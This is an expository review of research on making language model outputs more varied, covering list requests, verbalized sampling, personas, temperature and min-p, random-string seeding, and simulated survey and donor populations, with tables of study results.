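Liu and colleagues measured the quality of answers at each position in a list and found that later answers were worse on average and more uneven. Answers in a list also tend to be shorter than answers given alone. On 92 of *NoveltyBench*'s 100 hand-written prompts, a model picked at random gave answers about a third as long when asked for all possible answers as when asked for one.

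Their results on 1,000 real user requests show the trade-off between variety and quality. They collected 50 answers per request from 18 open models. For a model picked at random, repeated direct requests gave about 14 distinct answers with an average quality of 4.9 out of 10. Asking for all possible answers gave about 28 distinct answers with an average quality of 3.7. Asking for a list is better for someone who wants to look through many ideas and keep a few, while a direct request is better for someone who will use the first answer.

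Models also stop listing answers early. When Liu and colleagues asked five commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, for all the answers they could think of, a typical reply contained seven to nine. Collecting 50 answers therefore took several replies, and only 24 to 28 of the 50 were distinct.

The difference between one list and the next comes mostly from random sampling. Geng and colleagues showed this by having GPT-OSS 120B always choose the most likely token, which should make it return the same list every time. On everyday questions, this reduced variety by 38% for lists and 37% for verbalized sampling, leaving the variety within each list.

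### Combining lists with dice

Geng and colleagues' own method, Gacha Decoding, uses lists to generate options and leaves the choice to a random number generator. For a story about a dog, it works like this:

1. The model names a few decisions that will shape the story, such as the setting and the dog's role.
2. It lists options for the first decision, and the software picks one at random.
3. It lists options for the next decision that fit the choices so far, and the software picks again.
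4. After the last decision, the model proposes several complete plans. The software picks one, and the model writes the story.

Each choice changes the later options, so a few short lists can lead to many stories. Four decisions with ten options each give 10,000 combinations. The model also writes only one story at a time, which avoids the drop in quality that comes with long lists.

On Claude Opus 4.8, the method scored 13.1 on everyday questions and 11.8 on stories, well above both plain lists and verbalized sampling. Nearly 98% of the stories passed the quality filter, but only 80% of the everyday answers were judged valid, compared with 95% for direct requests. The method is also slower, since a story with four decisions takes about seven calls to the model.

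The method needs a random number generator. When Claude Opus 4.8 chose from its own lists instead, variety on everyday questions fell by half because it tended to pick options near the middle. A chatbot user could do a simple version by hand by asking for ten settings, rolling a ten-sided die to choose one, and then asking for a story set there.

### The most varied model depends on the question

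Another way to get more variety is to choose a different model for each question. Liu and colleagues compared the coverage scores of 18 open models. On 70% of the real user requests, one model scored at least 5% higher than any other. The leading model varied, and more than five models each led on at least 5% of the requests. Five commercial models showed the same pattern, with no overall winner.

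The best single model had a coverage of 23.8%. Always using the best model for each request would have raised this to 33.0%, but finding that model means trying all 18. Liu and colleagues trained a small program to predict the best model from the request, and using its predictions gave a coverage of 26.3%.

The best model for a question also depends on how the user asks it. The models that did best on each question under list requests reached only 14.7% coverage when used for direct requests, while a single model used throughout reached 18.5%.

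The 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, one of the smallest models tested, had the highest overall coverage. On average, about 43 of its 50 answers were distinct, with a quality of 3.0 out of 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave only 24 distinct answers, but their average quality was 5.0. Its coverage was lower, at 20.8%, but many users would probably prefer its shorter set of better answers.

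## Do originality instructions, personas and randomness settings help?

Asking for a list brings out variety because the model's earlier answers are in its context, but that doesn't help when different users each want a single answer. Telling a model to be original mostly reduces how often it gives its most common answer. Giving each conversation a different persona works better, and so does having the model base its choice on a random string. Raising the temperature often adds little variety and can make the text incoherent.

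### Five ways to ask for originality

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether rewording a request makes the answers more varied. They took their requests for metaphors about time and 11 other subjects and changed them in five ways:

- They asked for a "creative" metaphor.
- They asked for an original, memorable metaphor that avoids clichés.
- They asked the model to draw on an unexpected domain and offered "bonus points" for creativity.
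- They told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery.
- They asked the model to consider what most language models would write, then take a different approach.

The same 15 models answered every version 50 times. On average, all five rewordings made the embeddings more varied, both within each model and in the pooled answers. The poet persona had the largest effect, raising the average effective rank within a model from 17.4 to 28.9.

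Effective rank describes how many directions a set of embeddings spreads out in. Software finds a set of perpendicular directions and calculates each one's share of the total spread, p₁, p₂ and so on. Then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The effective rank is 1 if all the spread is in one direction and 10 if the spread is divided equally among ten directions. If three directions have 50%, 25% and 25% of the spread, it is about 2.8.

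Effective rank depends only on the shares, so answers that barely differ can still have a high effective rank. Of the 12 subjects, individual models' metaphors for time varied least by average distance but second most by effective rank, because the river metaphors differed slightly in many directions.

Average distance across the pooled answers increased too, by 30% with the poet persona. Longer answers can't explain this, because the poet persona's answers were about 26% shorter than the originals. But more varied wording could explain some of it.

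To check for new ideas, the researchers had Claude Fable 5 label the main idea in 100 answers per subject for the original request and two of the rewordings. The effective number of ideas in the table uses the same formula as effective rank, but with each idea's share of the answers instead of each direction's share of the spread.

| Request | Most common idea, as a share of classified answers | Effective number of ideas |
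|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 48% | 3.34 |
| Poet persona | 34% | 3.99 |
| Avoid the usual answer | 35% | 3.97 |

The most common idea became less dominant, but the increase in the number of ideas was not statistically significant. But the test could easily miss new ideas, because it counted an idea only if at least ten of the 100 answers shared it and left rarer ones unclassified. The share of unclassified answers rose from 20% to between 39% and 45% with the rewordings, and those answers could contain many rare ideas or just text that was hard to label.

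The rewordings did little to make different models' typical answers less alike. The average distance between those answers rose by 4% with the unexpected-domain wording and fell by 3% to 12% with the other four, although the answers' effective rank rose. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the rewordings made the metaphors better or worse.

### Why "be unique" adds few distinct answers

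In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang and colleagues tested rewording, in-context regeneration, and a system prompt that began "You are a producer of unique answers" and told the model to give each user a novel answer. The system prompt increased the number of distinct answers only slightly.

This is compatible with the larger changes in embeddings and in the most common idea's share. Suppose that in ten answers to the original request, seven use a river as the metaphor, one a thief, one a weaver and one a candle. After a request for originality, four use a river, three a thief, two a weaver and one a candle. There are four distinct metaphors both times, but the chance that two randomly chosen answers share a metaphor falls from 47% to 22%. Users would notice less repetition even though the model had produced no new metaphors.

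An originality instruction also gives the model no information about the answers other users received. Every new conversation starts with the same instruction, and a request for "a novel metaphor about time" can have a most likely answer, just as a request for "a metaphor about time" does.

### Famous inventors, tips and threats

Many popular prompting tricks have little effect on variety. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch, 2024) compared 35 prompts that asked GPT-4 to invent products under $50 for college students. For most prompts, the model wrote ten lists of 100 ideas. The table shows the average embedding similarity between ideas in the same list, so lower numbers mean more variety.

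| Source or prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Ideas from separate students | 0.243 |
| Draft titles, make them bolder and more different, then describe them | 0.255 |
| "Extremely creative entrepreneur" persona | 0.348 |
| Steve Jobs persona | 0.368 |
| Offer of a tip | 0.374 |
| Threat to turn the model off | 0.375 |
| Plain request | 0.377 |
| Boring person persona | 0.383 |
| Request with a *Harvard Business Review* article on brainstorming | 0.387 |
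| Request with information about how similar existing ideas were | 0.432 |

The researchers estimate that differences of about 0.01 or more are statistically significant, so the Steve Jobs persona did not clearly improve on a plain request. The brainstorming article made the ideas slightly more alike.

The large improvement came from the three-step prompt, which Meincke and colleagues call chain-of-thought prompting. The model lists 100 short titles, revises them to be bolder and more different, and then writes the descriptions. Part of this prompt's advantage in the table may come from the model, because the researchers ran it on a newer version of GPT-4 than they used for the other prompts.

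A further test used the newer version for both the plain request and the three-step prompt. The researchers generated about 1,200 ideas in one session and estimated how many unique ideas each prompt could eventually produce. They borrowed the method from ecologists, who estimate the number of fish in a pond from how often they catch the same fish again. The estimates were about 3,700 for the plain request and 4,700 for the three-step prompt. The three-step prompt's ideas were less repetitive until about the 750th, after which the difference became negligible.

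In about 15% of runs, the model skipped the revision and generated a statement that its ideas were bold enough. The researchers excluded these runs, so a user who tries the prompt once may see a smaller benefit than the study reported.

### A different persona for each conversation

Personas work much better when each conversation gets a different one. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, distinguish variety between conversations from variety within one. They argue that people start looking for ideas in different places because each person knows a different small part of what there is to know. A model draws on the same pooled knowledge in every conversation, so it tends to start in the same place.

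The researchers asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each, one idea at a time, and ran 99 conversations with a model in the same way. In one version, they gave the model the persona of a different famous or successful fitness industry figure in each conversation. In another, they picked ordinary personas, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, at random from a large public collection. They also tried the three-step prompt, alone and with the ordinary personas.

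An AI model sorted each idea by health goal, psychological need and type of product. The table shows how many of the 810 possible combinations appeared among roughly 990 ideas.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 89 | 63 | 68 |
| Three-step prompt | 162 | 135 | 144 |
| Fitness-industry personas | 164 | 196 | 172 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 215 | 198 |
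| Ordinary personas and three-step prompt | 264 | 274 | 263 |

The people's ideas covered 208 combinations. Ordinary personas more than doubled the variety of ideas from every model, bringing it roughly level with the people's. Adding the three-step prompt to the personas produced more variety than the people did.

Personas help because they vary the first idea in each conversation. Each idea falls under three categories, so the first ideas from ten conversations must cover at least three. GPT-5.6 Sol's first ideas covered 4.2 categories on average, so nearly all its conversations opened with the same kind of product. GPT-4o's covered 8.7 and people's 14.3. With ordinary personas, GPT-5.6 Sol's average rose to 13.1.

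Within a conversation, though, an ordinary persona narrowed the ideas. With a plain request, GPT-4o covered about 1.02 new categories with each additional idea, the same rate as people. An ordinary persona lowered the rate to 0.88, probably because the persona stays in the conversation and influences every later idea. Adding the three-step prompt raised it to 1.07. The fitness-industry personas made no clear difference to GPT-4o's rate, but both kinds of persona lowered the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 0.99 to about 0.82.

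Some of the three-step prompt's effect in this experiment may also come from its list format, because it asked for all ten ideas at once while the other conditions asked for one at a time. When Deng and colleagues had the model give its ideas one at a time, combining the prompt with personas still produced the most variety, but the gain over personas alone was smaller. They did not measure how useful or feasible the ideas were, so the extra combinations could include poor products.

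The same pattern appears in fiction. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) used ten AI personas to suggest story plots. Plots from the same persona were more alike, but the differences between personas made the whole collection more varied.

A persona also makes the prompt longer, and the extra length alone might change the answers. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) describes a way to check this using fake personas of the same length, with invented words in place of the meaningful ones. Models copied some of the invented words into their answers, and one answer mentioned a "shield from *nasnorn* rain". The researchers had to remove these words before measuring variety, because embeddings might otherwise count nonsense as a new idea.

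### Why temperature does so little

*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) explains that software applies a temperature T by raising each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. When a model has nearly all its probability on one token, a moderate increase in T leaves that token far ahead. A large increase makes the good alternatives more likely, but it does the same for thousands of bad ones.

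Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 99%, one good alternative has 0.9%, and 1,000 nonsense tokens share the remaining 0.1% equally. The last column shows the chance that a 20-token reply contains no nonsense tokens if every step has these probabilities.

| Temperature | Favourite | Good alternative | All nonsense tokens | 20 tokens without nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 98% |
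| 1.2 | 97% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 82% |
| 1.5 | 87% | 3.8% | 8.8% | 16% |
| 2 | 48% | 4.5% | 48% | almost 0% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes the good alternative five times as likely, but nonsense nearly 500 times as likely. Each nonsense token starts with a tiny probability, but there are so many that together they soon become more likely than the sensible tokens.

Experiments with high temperatures show a similar problem. When Deng and colleagues raised GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 1.5, the number of product combinations rose only from 89 to 97. At a temperature of 2, the text was often too garbled to classify. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), which studied models that respond to one another, found that their content generally moved furthest at middle temperatures.

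Raising the temperature can still help in some cases. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that variety increased with temperature, up to a maximum of 2. Changing the language in which a model reasoned also helped. Reasoning in a mixture of languages at a temperature of 1 gave about as much variety as reasoning in English at 2.

The effect of temperature also depends on what researchers measure. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found no systematic effect on style, but notes that temperature can affect content. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found no clear relationship between temperature and its score for convergent creativity, which usually means how well ideas meet a task's requirements. So a higher temperature doesn't always harm quality, at least within the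 range a study tests.

### The dispute over min-p

Min-p sampling is meant to give the variety of a high temperature without the nonsense. It removes every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the most likely token's. In the example at a temperature of 2, a fraction of 0.05 sets the cutoff at about 2.4%. This removes all the nonsense tokens but keeps the good alternative, which the model then picks about 9% of the time.

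The order of the steps matters. If min-p runs before the temperature adjustment, the limit is about 5%, so min-p removes the good alternative, at 0.9%, and no temperature setting can restore it.

*Turning Up the Heat* (2024) introduced min-p and reported that it improved both quality and diversity. The paper was among the highest-scoring submissions to ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined the earlier paper's evidence and concluded that it did not support these claims.

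In the original human study, people rated text from min-p, top-p and ordinary sampling, which uses temperature alone. The paper left out the ratings for ordinary sampling, a third of the total, until critics pointed this out. The critics then ran 12 tests comparing min-p with the other methods at three temperatures. Five favoured min-p before correction for the number of tests, and only one did afterwards. In written comments, more raters preferred ordinary sampling than preferred min-p.

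The original analysis combined all the settings into one test, including a top-p setting of 0.1, which is so restrictive that it put top-p at a disadvantage. Min-p's developers later ran a second human study with different settings and applied the temperature before removing tokens. They saw the results as support for min-p, but the critics point out that min-p did better than the alternatives only in conditions where its own scores were lower than elsewhere.

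The critics also tested several models on grade-school maths problems at 31 temperatures. Min-p generally did no better than the other methods when the critics tried the same number of settings for each. This test measured accuracy, so it provides little evidence about variety.

Min-p may still be useful at very high temperatures. The only comparison that remained significant was for quality at a temperature of 3, where min-p beat ordinary sampling. But there is little reason to set the temperature that high if a temperature of 1 gives better text.

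The dispute matters because Jiang and colleagues based their argument for a fix in training on the failure of min-p, a sampling method. If min-p doesn't increase variety, its failure is weak evidence about other methods. Rylan Schaeffer is lead author on both the min-p critique and the reanalysis of Jiang's study, so the two are not independent.

### Making a choice from a random string

A model that always chooses the same joke may still write a different string of random characters each time. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, use this to spread out its choices. If the request is for a story setting, the method could work like this:

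1. The model writes a random string, such as "mR4x".
2. It lists some possible settings, say five.
3. It adds up the characters' standard numerical codes. Here, 109 + 82 + 52 + 120 = 363.
4. It divides the total by the number of settings and keeps the remainder. Dividing 363 by 5 leaves 3.
5. It uses the remainder to choose a setting. Remainders start at 0, so 3 means the fourth setting.

The user only has to prompt the model to write a random string and use it to produce one diverse answer, because the model generates the arithmetic itself.

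The randomness still comes from ordinary token sampling, but the model now draws many characters for which it has no strong favourite and combines them into one choice. This works even if the characters are somewhat biased. Suppose the model chooses between two options by whether the sum of ten character codes is odd or even. If each code independently has a 70% chance of being odd, the sum is odd 49.99% of the time.

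Each character a model writes depends on those before it. Misaki and Akiba prove that a suitable formula can still turn the string into nearly even choices if the string is long enough and no character is too predictable. The method can fail if the model takes a shortcut, such as using only the first character when that character is nearly always the same.

For most open questions, the model usually made a list and picked one item. For creative writing, it more often made a template and used different parts of the string to fill in the details. This method resembles Gacha Decoding, but the model generates the randomness itself instead of getting it from outside software.

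Misaki and Akiba tested the method with DeepSeek-R1 on *NoveltyBench*'s 100 hand-written prompts, collecting eight answers to each. Their baseline prompt already asked for a diverse answer.

| Method | Temperature | Distinct answers in eight | Usefulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a diverse answer | 0.6 | 4.70 | 5.17 |
| Same request | 0.8 | 5.03 | 5.52 |
| Same request | 1.0 | 5.57 | 6.03 |
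| Reworded prompts | 0.6 | 5.63 | 5.57 |
| String Seed of Thought | 0.6 | 6.19 | 5.92 |

The random string gave the highest number of distinct answers, although raising the temperature to 1 gave a slightly higher usefulness score. On 1,000 prompts from real users, the method raised the number of distinct answers from 3.39 to 5.25 and the usefulness score from 4.08 to 4.86.

Unlike a list request, this method can give different answers to eight people who each ask once, because each conversation produces its own string. The model must be able to carry out the steps correctly, and Misaki and Akiba warn that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may fail. The method is also a poor choice for questions with one correct answer.

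### Saved preferences and personality settings

Chatbot apps commonly let people save custom instructions, choose a personality or have the app remember facts about them. These settings generally work by adding text to what the model reads before it answers. The experiments with personas and originality instructions put those instructions directly in prompts, so they are only indirect evidence about saved settings.

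A setting can change an answer without making answers more varied. If a chatbot always recommends the same car, a "quirky" personality might make it recommend one other car every time. The story-plot experiment suggests this is a risk, because each persona's plots were more alike. A saved instruction to be original could do better, since the poet persona made the most common metaphor less dominant. But the system prompt in *NoveltyBench*, which is closer to a saved instruction, added few distinct answers.

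Settings may do more for variety among users. If people's instructions and remembered facts differ as much as the ordinary personas did, their chatbots may give a wider range of answers. A small menu of personalities would help less. If each of four personalities had one favourite car, users would get four recommendations between them, but anyone who kept the same personality would get only one.

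Even developers who connect their own software to a model can't always set its temperature. GPT-5.6 Sol had no temperature setting when Deng and colleagues used it in August 2026. Personas and random strings need only a change to the prompt, so they can still work with such models.

Users can check whether a setting increases variety by asking the same question in ten new conversations with the setting on and ten with it off, then counting the distinct answers in each group. Comparing one reply from each group would show only whether the answer changed.

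## Does asking work on every kind of task?

Asking for variety helps on most kinds of task, but in different ways. When a question has several right answers, the model gives many more of them. Some ways of asking also make its random choices nearly fair. When the model simulates a group of people, the group resembles a real one more closely, though the simulation of each individual hardly improves.

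Many of these tasks require calibration, meaning that each answer comes up as often as it should. Variety only requires many different answers. If a model simulates 60 rolls of a fair die and gives 55 fours and one of each other number, it has given every possible answer, but in badly wrong proportions. A model that simulates a coin weighted to land heads 99% of the time should output "heads" in nearly every conversation, and more variety would make it worse.

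### Questions with many right answers

For a request such as "Name a US state", variety should mean more of the right answers and no wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on 40 questions of this kind, ten of them from the CoverageQA set. Each question had at least 20 right answers. Each method produced 100 answers per question, and lists and verbalized sampling gave 20 of these per reply.

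| Method | Share of the right answers found | Share of answers that were right | KL divergence from web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 10% | 100% | 14.43 |
| In-context regeneration | 51% | 96% | 5.38 |
| List request | 64% | 96% | 4.27 |
| Verbalized sampling | 67% | 96% | 3.50 |
| Verbalized sampling, several lists in one conversation | 71% | 96% | 3.22 |

Most of the gain came from asking for a list, which also produced about four wrong answers in every hundred. How well regeneration worked depended heavily on the model. Claude 4 Sonnet produced only 20% of the right answers through regeneration, but 80% with several verbalized lists in one conversation.

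The last column measures how far the model's answer frequencies diverge from those in RedPajama, a large collection of web pages. This divergence becomes infinite if the model never gives an answer that the web pages contain, so scores as high as 14 presumably come from replacing zeros with very small numbers. The fall from 14.43 to 4.27 therefore mostly reflects the model giving answers that were previously missing, which improves variety more than calibration.

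Lists eventually run out of new answers. On the simple questions that Liu and colleagues used, GPT-4o found 48% of the right answers within ten attempts with a plain list and 47% with verbalized sampling. After up to 1,000 attempts, those figures were 94% and 92%.

### Describing proportions is easier than following them

Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet for every possible answer to "Name a US state", with a probability for each. The stated probabilities were close to the states' shares of mentions in the RedPajama dataset, with a KL divergence of 0.13 for GPT-4.1 and 0.12 for Claude. A plain list, which names each state once and so gives each 2%, has a divergence of 0.44. Direct requests kept returning a few states, such as California and Texas.

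These are stated probabilities, not counts of actual answers, so a user who wants one well-calibrated answer would still have to pick a state at random, using the probabilities as weights.

Web mentions are also a questionable standard. Washington ranks third among the states, presumably because the search also counted the capital city and the first president. Someone who wants each state to have an equal chance would do better to pick from the plain list using a random number.

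The travel test in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* shows the same difference more starkly. Llama 3.3 70B had 300 US airports to choose from as destinations for a traveller flying from Indianapolis. It either chose a destination 300 separate times or stated a probability for each airport.

| Temperature | Different places in 300 single choices | Different places in the stated probabilities |
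|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 35 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 34 |

At the lower temperature, all 300 choices were Chicago's O'Hare airport. At the higher one, 97% were O'Hare and the rest were Midway, which is also in Chicago.

The comparison slightly overstates the variety in the stated probabilities, because the 35 and 34 places come from 20 and 18 replies combined. In the study's main results for Indianapolis, one reply contained 19 places and 20 replies contained 32. That is still far more variety than 300 single choices gave.

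The study has no data on where real travellers go, so it can't show whether the proportions are right. One reason to doubt them is that the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama gave the same most likely destination only 30% of the time across 20 traveller profiles. When their answers differ, at least one must be wrong about where real travellers with that profile are most likely to go.

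### Dice, coins and games

A random draw should have the right proportions and no exploitable pattern. Zhang and colleagues had models simulate 600 rolls of a six-sided die. Plain lists and verbalized sampling produced five rolls per reply. The average KL divergence from a fair die, where zero would be a perfect match, was 0.926 for direct requests, 0.119 for regeneration, 0.058 for plain lists and 0.027 for verbalized sampling.

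When asked directly, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro rolled a four 297 times, another number once and a third never. When asked for plain lists, it rolled four of the numbers 120 times each, a fifth 117 times and the last only three times. These 600 rolls came from 120 lists, so almost every list must have contained five different numbers and left out the same one. With verbalized sampling, each number came up between 70 and 120 times.

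A list like this can have nearly the right totals and still simulate dice poorly, because a player who has seen four of the rolls can guess a lot about the fifth.

The random-string method avoids this problem because each draw has its own conversation. Misaki and Akiba told models which options to choose between and how likely each should be, then made 100 draws and repeated the test ten times. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the results and the target, multiplied by 1,000, so 0 is a perfect match. Even a true random number generator scores above 0, since 100 draws rarely match the target exactly.

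| Draw | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, random string | DeepSeek-R1, plain | DeepSeek-R1, random string | Random number generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 15.6 | 4.4 | 36.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Coin with 30% heads | 117.3 | 9.6 | 69.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Rock, paper or scissors, equally likely | 60.6 | 7.1 | 106.3 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Nine options, one with 36% and the rest 8% each | 290.3 | 34.2 | 138.2 | 18.1 | 13.7 |

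For a fair coin, a 76 to 24 split scores 36.1 and a 58 to 42 split scores 3.0. GPT-4o's plain score for the weighted coin is exactly what a model would get by answering "tails" every time. The score was the same in all ten runs, so GPT-4o apparently never answered "heads" in 1,000 flips.

The method improved every result for the five models tested except QwQ-32B's fair-coin result, which worsened from 2.4 to 3.4.

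In further tests with DeepSeek-R1 and up to 64 options, the closest competing method was rewording the prompt 50 ways and shuffling the options. This worked well when all the options were equally likely, but less well when they weren't. Adding a random string generated by separate software to the prompt also helped, which suggests that the model could follow the proportions once it had a source of randomness.

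Misaki and Akiba also had the model play rock-paper-scissors against ten strong programs that had access to all previous moves. An unpredictable player should break even on average, and the model came close to that with the random-string method over 100 games per opponent. It scored lower when simply told to choose at random, and it lost consistently when free to choose its moves.

### Simulated donors

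A simulation of many people should reproduce the range of their behaviour. For some uses, each simulated person should also behave like the real person they represent. For example, suppose five people give nothing to charity and five give $2. A simulation that swaps the two groups gets the totals right but is wrong by $2 about every person.

Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling on conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to Save the Children. The donor could give up to $2 of their payment for taking part. A model played each of 200 real donors, using a short description of the person, and GPT-4.1 played the persuader. At each turn, the donor model wrote several possible replies with a probability for each, and the software picked one.

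The researchers compared the simulated and real totals using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A value of 0.39 means that, at some amount, the share of simulated people who gave that much or less differs from the share of real people who did by 39 percentage points.

| Donor simulation | Gap between the distributions | Average error per person |
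|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.390 | $0.65 |
| List request | 0.287 | $0.64 |
| Verbalized sampling, equal chance for each reply | 0.198 | $0.63 |
| Verbalized sampling, chance based on stated probabilities | 0.246 | $0.63 |
| Small model fine-tuned on real conversations | 0.119 | $0.61 |

For GPT-4.1 mini, the gap between the distributions fell from 0.514 to 0.291, while the error per person rose by only about a cent. Choosing among the replies with equal chances also gave better totals than using the stated probabilities, although the model decided how many replies to write in the equal-chances version and had to write five in the other.

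The simulated donors' language remained more complex than real people's. Real donors wrote at a US grade level of about 3.6, while simulated donors wrote at 5.1 with direct requests and 5.2 to 5.4 with verbalized sampling.

### Survey respondents

Companies and researchers increasingly use models in place of survey respondents. For each question, the share of simulated people giving each answer should match the real group, and each simulated person's answers should fit together as a real person's do. Suppose half of a group answers yes to two questions and the other half answers no to both. If half the simulated people say yes only to the first question and the other half say yes only to the second, each question gets the correct 50% yes, but no simulated person answers like a real member of the group.

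Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured this problem by having six models answer 100 questions from each of two US surveys, one about values and one about politics. The models played people described by up to eight attributes, such as age and sex. The researchers measured how far each real person's answers were from those of the most similar simulated person. They took the 95th percentile of these distances, to focus on the people the simulation matched worst, and divided it by the same figure for real people compared with one another. A ratio of 1 means the simulation matches real people as well as a second sample of real people would.

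| Source of the simulated people | Values survey | Politics survey |
|---|---|---|
| A second sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model of the answers and how pairs of them are related | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn separately from its real share | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Six language models, with the shares corrected | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |

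In the last row, the researchers adjusted the models' answers so that the total for each question matched the real one. The ratio fell but stayed above 1, which means much of the error lies in how the models combine answers. Before the adjustment, every model did worse than a method that draws each answer separately and ignores connections between them, though that method had the advantage of using data from the same real people.

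Some models simulated people who were too typical, and others gave combinations of answers unlike any real person's. Random variation did little to fix this. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 changed the ratio by at most 0.033. On a subset of the values survey, three open models still had ratios of 1.09 to 1.13 even with 10,000 simulated people per 100 real ones. Kumagae and Kaneko did not test verbalized sampling or random strings, which might work better.

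Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, tested asking for probabilities. Simulated people answered questions that allow several choices, such as which life events they had experienced in the past year. Across three surveys, nobody chose 66 of the 128 options, counting each option once per model. For example, no one in two of five models' panels had visited an emergency room, though 22% of real respondents had. When each simulated person instead gave a probability for every option, no option was left at zero. This result is easy to achieve, because a few small probabilities are enough to bring an option above zero.

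The probabilities also gave more accurate totals. Across nine comparisons, the average error was 12.4 percentage points for choices and 5.3 for probabilities. The second figure includes an adjustment Doudkin made to the probabilities for one survey that allowed at most two choices. Without that adjustment, two of the three models did much worse with probabilities on that survey.

But asking the same models what share of the population would choose each option, without simulating any people, gave an error of 6.3 and was more accurate than the simulated choices in all nine comparisons. Accurate totals therefore don't prove that a model can simulate individuals. Doudkin discloses a commercial interest in simulated panels, which if anything makes this conclusion more persuasive, because it runs against that interest.

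Stated probabilities can also be badly wrong. In *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option. On six survey questions, its predicted shares missed the real ones by 1.9 to 23.5 percentage points. They also built simulated people one answer at a time, with each answer affecting the next. In both cases they tried, reversing the order of the later questions changed the simulated population. This would not happen if the probabilities all described one consistent population.

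### Code and mathematics

In code and mathematics, answers should vary in their method. Five rewordings of one calculation will all repeat any mistake in it, and two programs with different variable names may run the same algorithm. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) points out that repeated attempts at a proof are useful only if they follow different lines of reasoning. *PRISM* (2026) says that repeated samples from post-trained models return to the same paths, and addresses this with further training instead of a prompt.

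Asking for variety may change more than wording. In the experiment by Troshin and colleagues on grade-school maths, asking for lists or for one new solution at a time increased the share of distinct calculation steps. But two solutions can use different steps within the same overall method, so the models may not have found new methods.

Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for plausible but wrong solutions to 50 maths problems. Such solutions can be useful as training data. With direct requests, only 34% of the solutions were wrong, compared with 65% for lists and 74% for verbalized sampling. The share that were both wrong and new was 18%, 41% and 50%, respectively.

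Variety may matter more when a model writes problems for another model to learn from. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition-style maths questions with each method. Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions, and the researchers trained three small models on these questions and solutions. The table shows the average score on three maths tests.

| Training questions | Average score |
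|---|---|
| None | 32.8% |
| Direct requests | 30.6% |
| Lists | 34.3% |
| Verbalized sampling | 36.1% |
| Verbalized sampling, several lists in one conversation | 37.5% |

Questions from direct requests made the small models worse on average, while questions from verbalized sampling made them better. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, but the questions may also have differed in difficulty or quality. Some of the questions need checking, since one published example of verbalized sampling describes a line from corner A of a triangle that bisects the angle at corner C, which is impossible.

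### Facts with one right answer

When a question has one right answer, variety can help only by providing more guesses to check. Zhang and colleagues gave nine models 300 factual questions from SimpleQA, a difficult test with short answers, and collected five answers per question. They counted the first answer in a list, or the answer with the highest stated probability in verbalized sampling, as the model's main answer.

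| Method | Main answer right | At least one of five right |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 31.0% | 43.0% |
| List request | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| Verbalized sampling | 32.9% | 44.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, one answer | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning with verbalized sampling | 34.8% | 48.5% |

On average, asking for several answers did not make the main answer less accurate. Having the model reason first helped more than asking it for probabilities. But plain lists made some models much less accurate. Accuracy fell from 41.6% to 31.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 44.0% to 37.0% for GPT-4.1. With verbalized sampling, Qwen3-235B scored 38.1% and GPT-4.1 stayed at 44.0%.

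These results depend on using only the main answer. With verbalized sampling, the full set of answers contains the right one in only 44.8% of cases, so someone who picked at random from five different answers would be right at most 9% of the time. The same risk applies to practical advice with one right answer, such as the safe dose of a medicine, where a mistake could do more harm than in a trivia question.

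### Harmful requests

Asking for several answers might also give a model more chances to produce something dangerous. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 353 harmful requests and six models. On average, the models refused 98.2% of direct requests, 97.2% of list requests and 97.5% of requests that used verbalized sampling.

The researchers conclude that verbalized sampling does not significantly weaken safety, and the difference they measured is small. Regeneration had a slightly higher refusal rate than direct requests. But the test used ready-made harmful questions, so it provides little evidence about what a determined attacker could achieve by adapting the wording. The developers of verbalized sampling also ran the accuracy and safety tests themselves, on models released up to 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

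### Results by task

| Task | What should vary | Effect of asking | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many right answers | The right answer given | Found 64% to 71% of them, up from 10% | About 4% of answers were wrong |
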